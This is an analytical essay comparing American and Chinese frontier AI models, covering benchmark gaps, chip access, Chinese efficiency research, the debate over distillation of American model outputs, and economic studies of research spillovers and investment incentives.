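The difference between CAISI's and Epoch AI's headline numbers overstates their disagreement. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. That gap is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost two points higher and was only five to six months behind. CAISI's estimate is therefore more accurate for DeepSeek than for China as a whole.

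The gap between Chinese and American models is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, and then grows until the next one. The day before K3's release, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at a level American companies had reached seven to eight months earlier. By late November, about nine months had passed since American companies reached K3's level. That week, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Part of any such increase may reflect the wait for the next Chinese flagship.

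The gap can almost disappear if a Chinese model is compared with an unsuitable American one. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had written that K3 toppled the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag. K3 did beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was only seven weeks old, in some rankings. But Opus 4.8 was not the American frontier even when it came out, because OpenAI had already released stronger models in March and April.

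Percentage gaps are even less informative, because they depend on how hard the tests are and where the scale starts. Easy tests bring every model close to full marks. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and at about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, V4.1 Flash scored 39, 26 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's 53.

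Developers know which public tests people will use and can train models towards them, which also inflates some scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, its index understates the gap.

The gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled when Artificial Analysis overhauled its index in September, although neither model had changed. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked K3 third with 57 points, two behind Sol. The new version includes tests whose questions Artificial Analysis keeps private. On that version, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* lists K3 at 44, while Sol's score works out at about 49. K3 may have been tuned to the old tests, or the new ones may be better at separating strong models.

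Other new tests give mixed results. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which has AI agents prepare taxes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2 per cent and K3 none. In a coding test that Ruby on Rails (2026) ran on its own web framework, K3 scored 90 per cent, the same as Fable 5 and six points above Sol. K3 evidently codes well, but its performance seems to drop more than its rivals' on unfamiliar work.

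All of these measures leave out models that only their developers can use. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, who has little reason to flatter American competitors, has warned that the gap may be widening because American companies hold back many models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, notes that Anthropic was already using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter reckoned that counting Mythos would lengthen a two-month gap to about six months.

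### The gap since 2023

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that, through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The table below uses Epoch AI's more recent scores to compare each Chinese model, on its release day, with the American records just below and just above it.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Months behind |
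|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 14 or more |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 3 to 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5 to 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 to 5 |

Most of the catching up happened in 2024, partly because the leaders had slowed down. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and GPT-4o, released 14 months after it, scored less than three points higher. Chinese developers could close a 14-month gap by gaining about five points.

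The gap nearly closed in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 scored three points below OpenAI's o1, which was only five weeks old. By then the frontier was advancing more than twice as fast as before, and the gap widened again as American companies released a series of stronger reasoning models. Chinese developers have since matched the faster pace but have not come closer than R1 did.

Estimates made at the time loosely match this history. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind in May 2025. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was two to three months after it. The size of that drop probably reflects how far people had underrated Chinese developers more than what DeepSeek changed.

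### Repeating what others have shown to work

Followers have an advantage even if no secrets leak. Once OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, every competitor knew the approach was worth spending money and chips on. If this were the main reason for the short gap, other American companies should also trail the leader by a few months, and they do. The longest lead since GPT-4's has been o1's, at a little over three months.

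In July 2026, Moonshot's K3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. The newest models from Meta and SpaceXAI were seven to eight months behind the American record, further behind than K3. These companies have far more money and chips than Moonshot.

But not every developer follows closely. In April 2026 the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5, which performed at a level American companies had reached 16 months earlier. The ease of repeating known results may explain why a capable developer is months behind rather than years, but not why China has several such developers and Europe has none.

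### Chips

If access to chips explained the gap, Chinese developers would be weakest in the parts of development that need the most compute, and they would fall further behind when chip supplies tightened. In a 2025 count of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The count is by location, so China's share excludes capacity that Chinese developers rent abroad.

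The ratio for individual models can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it calls that figure speculative, and that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro. By these estimates, DeepSeek got within a point of GPT-5's score with roughly a seventh of the compute. In an earlier, more extreme case, xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after R1 and got almost the same score with nearly 90 times as much training compute.

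Some of this reduction in compute is due to general progress over time. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That would account for a factor of two between GPT-5 and V4 Pro and leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Efficient engineering or distillation could explain the rest, and low compute figures aren't enough to determine which.

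K3's strengths and weaknesses fit a shortage of chips. In *On Kimi K3*, the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that K3 is about six months behind overall, but further behind in pretraining, which needs the most chips, and closer in the later stages of training. Chan told Congress that both chips and capital constrain Chinese developers, particularly the start-ups. Chinese models would not be as good as they are without American chips, and the shortage of those chips probably helps keep the models behind. But this does not explain how Chinese developers do so much with the chips they have.

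### Chinese research

Chinese developers have published several methods that save compute or memory and that work for other people, as one would expect if Chinese research mattered.

One of DeepSeek's is multi-head latent attention, which it introduced with V2 in 2024. A language model refers back to all the earlier text each time it writes a token. To avoid recomputing everything, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In a long conversation this store fills the chip's memory and limits how many customers the chip can serve. DeepSeek's model stores one short list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it:

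c = W_down · h,  k = W_K · c,  v = W_V · c

Here, h is the model's internal description of the token, c is the short list of numbers the model stores, k and v are the keys and values, and each W is a table of numbers learned in training. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, whereas V3 stores 576, including 64 that record the token's position. Most developers already used versions of attention that stored fewer numbers than the ordinary kind, so the practical saving is smaller, but DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93 per cent less memory for this storage than its previous model.

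DeepSeek also improved sparse expert layers. Google researchers had popularised dividing parts of a network into "experts" and using only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and added one that processes every token so that the others don't all learn the same basics. V3 has 256 specialised experts in each of these layers and uses eight of them for each token. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used for any one token, so training it took about an eighteenth of the compute that a model using all of them would have needed.

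Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In OpenAI's 2017 method, a second network, often as large as the model itself, predicts how well each attempt should go, and training rewards attempts that beat the prediction. DeepSeek dropped the second network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the group's:

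Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, without worked examples and with rewards based only on the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His comment is strong evidence of independent discovery because he worked for a competitor.

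Moonshot's best-known work is on efficiency. Its serving system, Mooncake, uses separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers, because reading needs processing power and writing needs fast memory. It also stores the keys and values the model computes from text in cheap memory across the data centre, so that they can be reused when the same text reappears. Moonshot reported that Mooncake let its Kimi chatbot handle 75 per cent more requests.

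Moonshot adapted Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training that the American researcher Keller Jordan developed. Moonshot reported matching the standard method's results with about half the compute. Stanford researchers later measured a smaller speedup, of 10 to 40 per cent, which shrank as models grew. In K3, each block of layers can also draw selectively on the outputs of earlier blocks instead of receiving one running total. In Moonshot's tests, this saved a further 20 per cent of training compute.

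Chinese experts are modest about this record. Tang told China Daily that China still needs more breakthroughs of its own, and Yu Xiaohui, former head of a government research academy, said the country lags in original innovation. Most of the methods above improve on American ideas. They also save compute, which matters most to developers short of chips.

### Is distillation the core?

If distillation were the main cause, Chinese models should be strongest at the skills distillers target and weak where American models refuse to answer. They should also fall behind when they lose access to the American models, and rarely lead at anything. Consistent with this, K3 is strong at coding and weak at cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for the cyber result, since distillers can't copy exploit-writing from a model that refuses to do it.

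GLM-5.3 weakens that argument. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, yet Zhipu then improved GLM-5.3's own skills so much that it delayed releasing the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored higher than any other on one exploit-detection benchmark in Zhipu's own tests, and all its improvements over GLM-5.2 came from fine-tuning. Zhipu may have used answers from other American models, but it evidently didn't need Fable 5's. Chinese models generally are also catching up in cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind on cyber tests, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

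The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim about distillation, calling it "the core" of Chinese developers' strategy. Their best evidence is that the companies continued their distillation campaigns after Anthropic exposed them, which would be odd if the data were of little use. Anthropic's account of its own experiments also suggests that the data is useful.

Chan, Fedasiuk, Nathan Lambert (an American researcher who trains open-weight models) and Anastasios Angelopoulos (Arena's chief executive) disagree, saying distillation alone can't explain the results. R1-Zero is probably the best evidence for their view. DeepSeek acknowledged in a 2025 *Nature* paper that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so even R1-Zero may have learned something from them indirectly. But other laboratories have since used the published method to teach models to reason without any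 of o1's hidden working. K3's first place in web design also supports their view a little, because a distilled model that surpasses its teacher after reinforcement learning owes some of its performance to that training. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Angelopoulos calling K3 possibly the year's biggest release.

The timing also gives some support to doubts that distillation explains the narrow gap. It had already fallen from over a year to three or four months by September 2024. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, and Anthropic's large counts are all from 2026. During the period of heaviest documented distillation, the gap stayed at roughly four to eight months. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the frontier was moving much faster by then and Chinese developers might have fallen further behind without American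 data.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Distillation could be central to how these companies train their models and still be far from enough to produce K3. The subsidy claim depends on how many months Chinese developers would lose without distillation. Anthropic forecasts that closing off both chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. That implies that losing both would set Chinese developers back at least seven months, but the forecast doesn't separate the two effects. The evidence so far suggests that distillation speeds up work on particular skills, above all coding and operating software, but did little to bring Chinese developers within a year of the frontier.

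### How to find out

No public study measures how much distillation alone has helped Chinese models. Only the Chinese companies could train the same model with and without data from American models, and they don't publish such comparisons. Even such a comparison would overstate the data's value, because a developer without Claude's answers would use something else, such as answers from an open-weight model or more reinforcement learning.

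An American developer could run a fair experiment by training one copy of a Chinese open-weight base model on Claude's reasoning traces, a second on traces from the best open-weight model, and a third on the base model's own successful attempts. It would then give all three the same amount of reinforcement learning and test them on private questions. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-point advantage for the copy trained on Claude's traces would equal about two and a half months of progress. Anthropic has the traces and the compute to do this, and it could publish the figures from the related experiments it says it has already run.

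The safeguards that Anthropic reported in October could help show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, although the United States began restricting chips for South-East Asia at about the same time. A growing gap alone therefore wouldn't show which measure caused it. Comparing skills would help, because a chip shortage should slow progress on all of them, while losing Claude's answers should hurt coding and software tasks most. Similarly, if Alibaba and Moonshot slow down while ByteDance and Tencent, which neither Anthropic nor the agencies accused, keep their pace, distillation was probably important.

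## What economics says about research that rivals can copy

Even if Chinese developers gain several months from American research, American developers may still earn enough to keep investing, or may invest more to regain their lead. Economists have studied such questions since at least the 1960s, mostly in manufacturing. In their terms, spillovers are the benefits of research to people who did not pay for it, and appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps.

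### Why knowledge is hard to own

The basic analysis comes from *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), which treats invention as the production of information. One person's use of information doesn't reduce the amount available to others, and keeping others from using it is difficult and expensive. A buyer can copy it at almost no cost and pass it on, a company that uses it in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them to their next job.

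Patents give inventors only partial protection. Arrow imagined someone discovering that a metal resists high heat, and another inventor using that discovery to test chemically related metals. The second inventor ought to pay something for the discovery, but no patent office could keep track of such debts. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they have it for free.

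Society gets the most from existing knowledge when everyone can use it for free. But companies that expect to give their results away have little commercial reason to produce them. Arrow therefore expected private companies to do too little research, especially basic research. He doubted that any law could make information fully ownable, and wanted governments and other non-profit funders to pay for more research. By this reasoning, leakage benefits society by letting more people use the research, but it also gives the developer less reason to do more.

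This analysis applies to distillation, papers and open weights, but not to chips. Anthropic can still sell Claude after Alibaba has trained on Claude's answers, whereas an American company can't use a server that smugglers have taken to China.

### Spillovers and business stealing

When a company does research, its competitors can learn from its ideas, which economists call a spillover, and lose customers to the resulting product, which economists call business stealing. A spillover lets someone produce more or better goods than before, whereas business stealing moves profit from one company to another.

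Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how much American companies overlapped in the fields where they patented and the markets where they sold. IBM and Intel, for example, used similar technology but sold mostly different products, so Intel's research could help IBM without taking its customers. IBM and Apple both sold personal computers, so Apple's research could both help IBM and take its customers. To isolate the effect of research spending, the economists used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter that spending for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is.

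Spillovers clearly outweighed business stealing. In the main estimate, extra research returned 21 per cent to the company that did it and 55 per cent to the economy as a whole. The data covered about 700 listed companies with patents, mostly manufacturers, from 1981 to 2001. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen to four, from about three.

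Case studies give similar results. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes three studies that together cover 57 industrial innovations. The median return to society ranged from 56 to 99 per cent across the studies, and the median return to the innovating company from 24 to 36 per cent. Mansfield considered such studies a weak basis for policy, but thought it remarkable that their results agreed so well.

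These averages are a poor guide to leakage between direct competitors because they include many companies that share technology but not customers, while Anthropic and Moonshot share both. When Moonshot learns from Claude, its users get a better model, but some of Moonshot's new income may come from Anthropic's customers. Taking customers from rivals, known as business stealing, can also lead companies to do more research than is best for society. If two developers each spend $1 billion mainly to win the same customers from each other, much of that spending does little for anyone else.

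### How much innovators keep

Innovators receive only a tiny fraction of the social returns from new technology, according to Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005). In a 2004 version, Nordhaus estimated their share at about 2.2 per cent for the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7 per cent of the value of an advance, and that their extra profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

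A company may well keep more than 2 per cent of the value of its own inventions, because Nordhaus's figure covers productivity growth from all sources, including advances that owed much to universities and government laboratories. Even 2 per cent can be enough to make an invention profitable. If an invention costs $1 billion and is worth $100 billion to society, a company that keeps 2 per cent of that value receives $2 billion, twice what it spent.

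This is how innovators can keep so little of the total and still earn returns above 20 per cent. A developer deciding whether to train a new model compares the income it expects with the cost. The benefit that Chinese competitors get from the model affects that decision only if it reduces the developer's own income.

### What copying costs

In the industries that economists have measured, copying costs less than inventing but is still expensive. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published data in 1981 on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Mansfield reports that, on average, a competitor that copied a product legally spent about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent as long. The costs included factories and marketing as well as research. The figures for 14 of the products were the innovators' own estimates, because no copy existed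 yet.

Copying costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator spent. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator's patents did not disclose know-how gained from long experience.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for frontier models. Copying a single skill such as coding is probably cheap, but copying a whole model probably costs far more because distillation replaces only part of the work.

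Patents raised the cost of copying in these industries by a median of only 11 per cent, and competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. Outside the drug industry, companies said they would have introduced more than three-quarters of their patented innovations without patents. Drug companies depended on patents much more, because a competitor could often work out a new drug's composition quickly and cheaply. In a 1987 survey by Richard Levin and colleagues at Yale, research managers in most industries rated a head start as better protection than patents.

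A frontier model is harder to copy than a drug but easier to copy than a machine built on secret know-how. Anyone with an account can study its answers, much as a chemist can analyse a pill, but the answers don't reveal its weights or most of how its developer trained it.

Copying research also takes skill. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly so that they can understand and use what others discover, an ability now called absorptive capacity. From evidence on American manufacturers in the 1970s, they concluded that spillovers within an industry can encourage research, because companies have more to learn from others and need their own research to learn it. This helps explain why Chinese developers have gained more from published American work than developers in many other countries.

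A simple growth model shows what a follower can achieve by copying. In the version given by Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, the follower's growth in one period is

g = μₙ(γ − 1) + μₘ(1/a − 1)

Here a is the follower's productivity as a fraction of the leader's. The first term is growth from the follower's own innovations, where μₙ is how intensively it innovates and γ is the factor by which an innovation multiplies productivity. The second term is growth from copying, where μₘ is the share of the gap that copying closes in each period. As the follower catches up, a approaches 1 and the second term approaches zero, so a follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone.

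Suppose the leader improves by 10 per cent a year, the follower's own research adds 4 per cent, and copying closes half the gap each year. The gap then settles at 12 per cent, where copying supplies the other 6 per cent of growth the follower needs to keep pace. If new safeguards halve the rate of copying, the gap widens to 24 per cent and stays there. The follower keeps falling further behind only if copying stops completely and its own research doesn't speed up.

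The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the leader's pace doesn't depend on the follower. But the model suggests that measures against leakage would probably give American developers a longer lead without making it grow year after year. It also shows why a fairly steady gap, such as the one between American and Chinese models since 2024, is consistent with a lot of copying.

### How a shorter lead can reduce investment

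IAPS warns that distillation could weaken the commercial incentives to invest in frontier AI, but does not estimate by how much. An invented example shows how this could happen. A developer spends $1 billion on a model that it can sell for 12 months. After the cost of running the model, it earns $150 million a month while it is ahead and $30 million a month once a rival has caught up. If the lead lasts L months, its total income in millions of dollars is

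150L + 30(12 − L) = 360 + 120L

With a seven-month lead, the developer takes in $1.2 billion and makes a $200 million profit. With a four-month lead, it takes in $840 million and loses $160 million. It breaks even with a lead of five and a third months. Investors who expect a four-month lead would not put $1 billion into the model, so the developer would have to train a cheaper one or none at all.

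The result depends heavily on how much income the developer loses when the rival catches up. If the developer's income fell only to $100 million a month, because customers trusted it or had built their software around its model, it would make a profit with either lead. The example also assumes that leakage shortens the lead by three months, but nobody has measured the real figure.

American developers' leads over one another have also been short. If OpenAI catches up with Anthropic after three months, Anthropic loses much less from a Chinese model arriving in the fourth month instead of the seventh than it would if it were still ahead of OpenAI.

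Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that customers spread their use of frontier models across about a dozen providers. The market scores about 1,150 on the concentration index that American competition authorities use, roughly the same as a market split equally among nine companies. A monopoly would score 10,000, and the authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

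A Chinese follower can still hurt an American developer in ways that an American follower would not. Its model may be much cheaper, and if it publishes the weights, other companies can sell access to the same model and push the price down further. Stopping leakage to China would therefore protect some of the American developer's income, but probably less than the example suggests.

### Why a close rival can increase investment

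Arrow also showed that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than an inventor in a competitive industry, because the profit from a monopolist's new product partly replaces profit it already earns.

To include this effect in the same example, suppose the developer already has an older model. Without a close rival, the older model would earn $120 million a month for another year, and the new one would earn $150 million. The older model earns nothing if a close rival has already overtaken it.

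| Situation | Year's income from the old model | Year's income from the new model | Gain from building it | Gain minus the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $1.44 billion | $1.8 billion | $360 million | −$640 million |
| Rival catches up after seven months | $0 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | +$200 million |
| Rival catches up after four months | $0 | $840 million | $840 million | −$160 million |

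The developer builds the new model only when the rival takes seven months to catch up. Without a rival, it can keep earning money from the old model, and if the rival catches up very quickly, it can't recover the cost of building the new one.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in British data. They studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to about the middle of the range and then fell, forming an upside-down U. The pattern held when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate the effect of competition. Research spending followed the same shape, but they had too little data to rule out chance.

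According to one economic theory, companies with similar technology innovate to escape competition, because a lead would restore the profits that competition has cut. Competition discourages innovation by companies that are far behind, because they have little profit to protect and would earn less from catching up than if competition were weaker.

These findings are about competition, not copying. Arrow's comparison assumes the inventor can charge others for using the invention, and low profit margins don't show that companies are copying one another. A Chinese developer that reached the frontier entirely through its own research would put the same pressure on OpenAI to improve its models as one that copied. But copying also shortens OpenAI's next lead, which reduces the reward for improving.

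A close follower should make the leader invest more when the leader would lose customers by not improving its models and a new lead would last long enough to pay for itself. It should make the leader invest less when it can copy each new model before the leader has recovered the model's cost. This drop in investment is more likely at a developer that depends on outside investors, who can refuse to fund another round, than at one such as Google that can pay from other profits. It also becomes more likely as models get more expensive, unless monthly income grows just as fast.

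American developers have raised their spending since DeepSeek released R1. This suggests that the deterrent effect has not dominated so far, though they might have spent more without close Chinese competition. A leader can also respond by releasing models sooner, at some risk to safety.

### The world's gain and America's loss

Economists who study spillovers between countries usually ask whether research in one country raises productivity in others. Coe and Helpman's *International R&D Spillovers* (1995) is the standard starting point. The study covered 21 industrialised countries and Israel between 1971 and 1990. One of its equations was

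log TFP = α + β₁ log S_d + β₂ · m · log S_f

TFP, or total factor productivity, is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S_d is the country's accumulated domestic research, S_f is that of its trading partners, and m is its imports relative to the size of its economy. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. A positive β₂ means that foreign research raises a country's productivity, and by more in countries that import more.

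The estimates showed large benefits from foreign research, especially for smaller countries. The working-paper version (Coe and Helpman, 1993) estimated that about a quarter of the benefits of research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners. *North-South R&D Spillovers* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 1995) found substantial benefits for 77 developing countries as well. *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (2009), by the same three economists, confirmed the main results for industrialised countries using newer methods. It also found that spillovers depend on a country's institutions, such as its patent protection.

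Other economists have questioned Coe and Helpman's methods. One group reanalysed their data with a different statistical technique and found no significant spillovers. Another economist's work suggested that trade patterns matter less than Coe and Helpman thought. Luintel and Khan, in *Are International R&D Spillovers Costly for the United States?*, argued that pooling countries hides large differences between them, and estimated the effect separately for ten industrialised countries between 1965 and 1999.

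They found that the United States appeared to lose from research abroad. A 1 per cent increase in the other nine countries' accumulated research was associated with a fall in American productivity of 0.17 per cent by one method and 0.07 per cent by another. They interpret this as a sign that countries catching up with the United States take market share and investment from American companies.

This is the closest academic support for the fear that a technological follower harms the United States, but it is weak evidence about AI. The data end in 1999 and don't include China. The study measured how foreign research affects American productivity, not what happens when American research leaks. American productivity stagnated from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s while foreign research was growing, and the two trends may have had different causes. When Luintel and Khan used only business research,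 the estimated effect on the United States was sometimes too small to distinguish from zero.

A gain for the world can still be a loss for the United States, because the world total includes gains to people in other countries. In the lead-time example, the American developer lost $360 million when its lead shrank from seven months to four. Suppose a Chinese rival gained $160 million of that in sales, and customers saved the other $200 million through lower prices, with half the savings going to American customers. Leaving aside the rival's costs, the world has lost nothing, because the money has only changed hands. The United States has lost $260 million, which is the developer's loss minus the $100 million that American customers saved.

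Lower prices also attract people who could not afford the model before. Their benefit is a net gain for the world, and for the United States too if they live there. But if the American developer cancels its next model as a result, the world and the United States both lose what that model would have been worth to its users and to later researchers. Estimates of social returns suggest that this loss would usually be much larger than what the developer would have earned. Large spillovers therefore increase both the benefit of sharing existing research and the loss from cancelling new research.

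None of these calculations includes political or military power. Akimitsu recalls Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a country can gain influence over others that depend on its trade. If businesses around the world come to rely on Chinese models, the Chinese government may gain influence even where American developers lose no sales. The US government may also care more about its lead over China than about how much either country gains. A Chinese hospital that uses a better model to read scans adds to the world's welfare with little or no harm to Americans. The same improvement in a Chinese military intelligence system could harm the United States even if no American company lost a customer.

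## Who gains and who loses so far

Customers and chip makers have gained the most from competition between American and Chinese models. American developers have cut some prices, but their revenue has multiplied, while the Chinese start-ups that compete with them appear to earn little. These results come from Chinese competition as a whole, and leakage explains only part of that competition. Chinese developers would be selling cheap models even without data from American ones, though those models would probably be weaker. Nobody has measured how much leakage contributes.

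### How markets reacted to R1 and K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how share prices moved when DeepSeek released R1 and when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured the change in closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1 and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3. The R1 window starts four days after the model's release because prices hardly moved until people had tried it and analysts had written about it.

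| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies lost value. DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than expected, and sold Nvidia. Moonshot did not claim a very low training cost for K3, and priced it closer to the American models. Taboga thinks investors therefore saw Moonshot as one more credible supplier, which hurt companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and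 Tencent, which have many other businesses, hardly fell.

If investors had believed that leakage was hurting American developers, K3 would probably have lowered the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic the most. But neither company's shares were listed at the time, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people trade.

Taboga presents all the figures as descriptions and doesn't try to isolate the models' effects. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July investors were also reassessing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The R1 window spans a weekend, so it captures only one day's change in prices, while the K3 window captures two. The study is better evidence of which companies investors thought were exposed than of how much either model cost them.

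### American developers and their investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown quickly since R1 appeared. The table below draws on Nolan for Anthropic and Dina for OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 figure is an estimate based on its revenue almost tripling in a year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
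| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter of 2026 | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic makes money on an adjusted basis, which excludes pay in shares and some charitable charges, while OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it takes in.

Anthropic's accounts contain one direct sign of price pressure. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3.5 per cent of third-quarter sales. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, and Bloomberg listed those cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's growth. Neither company's figures separate the effects of Chinese and American competition, but the two companies probably did more to lower each other's prices than any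 Chinese developer did.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of how it had to account for money borrowed through convertible notes. Lenders can exchange these notes for shares, so Anthropic had to record a loss as the shares became more valuable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It had raised $141 billion from investors and had $131 billion on hand.

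In November, Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). No company had ever raised more in a first share sale. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors bought them despite nine months of public accusations about distillation, several of them from Anthropic. They may have thought the leakage was small, or that American developers would make money despite it.

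Some people in the industry are less confident. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quotes an AI investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95 per cent of businesses' queries, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic the hardest 5 per cent. The two companies would presumably charge high prices for these, but the revenue might not pay for the data centres they have ordered.

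### Chip makers and cloud companies

Investors who sold Nvidia shares because of R1 misjudged demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled between April 2025 and April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion, according to Taboga. People asked for many more answers because they were cheaper, and models that reason at length or work as agents use more computing power for each task.

Open-weight models also need chips to run. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) reports that running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars. Nvidia can therefore earn money from K3's success, whether or not Moonshot learned anything from Claude.

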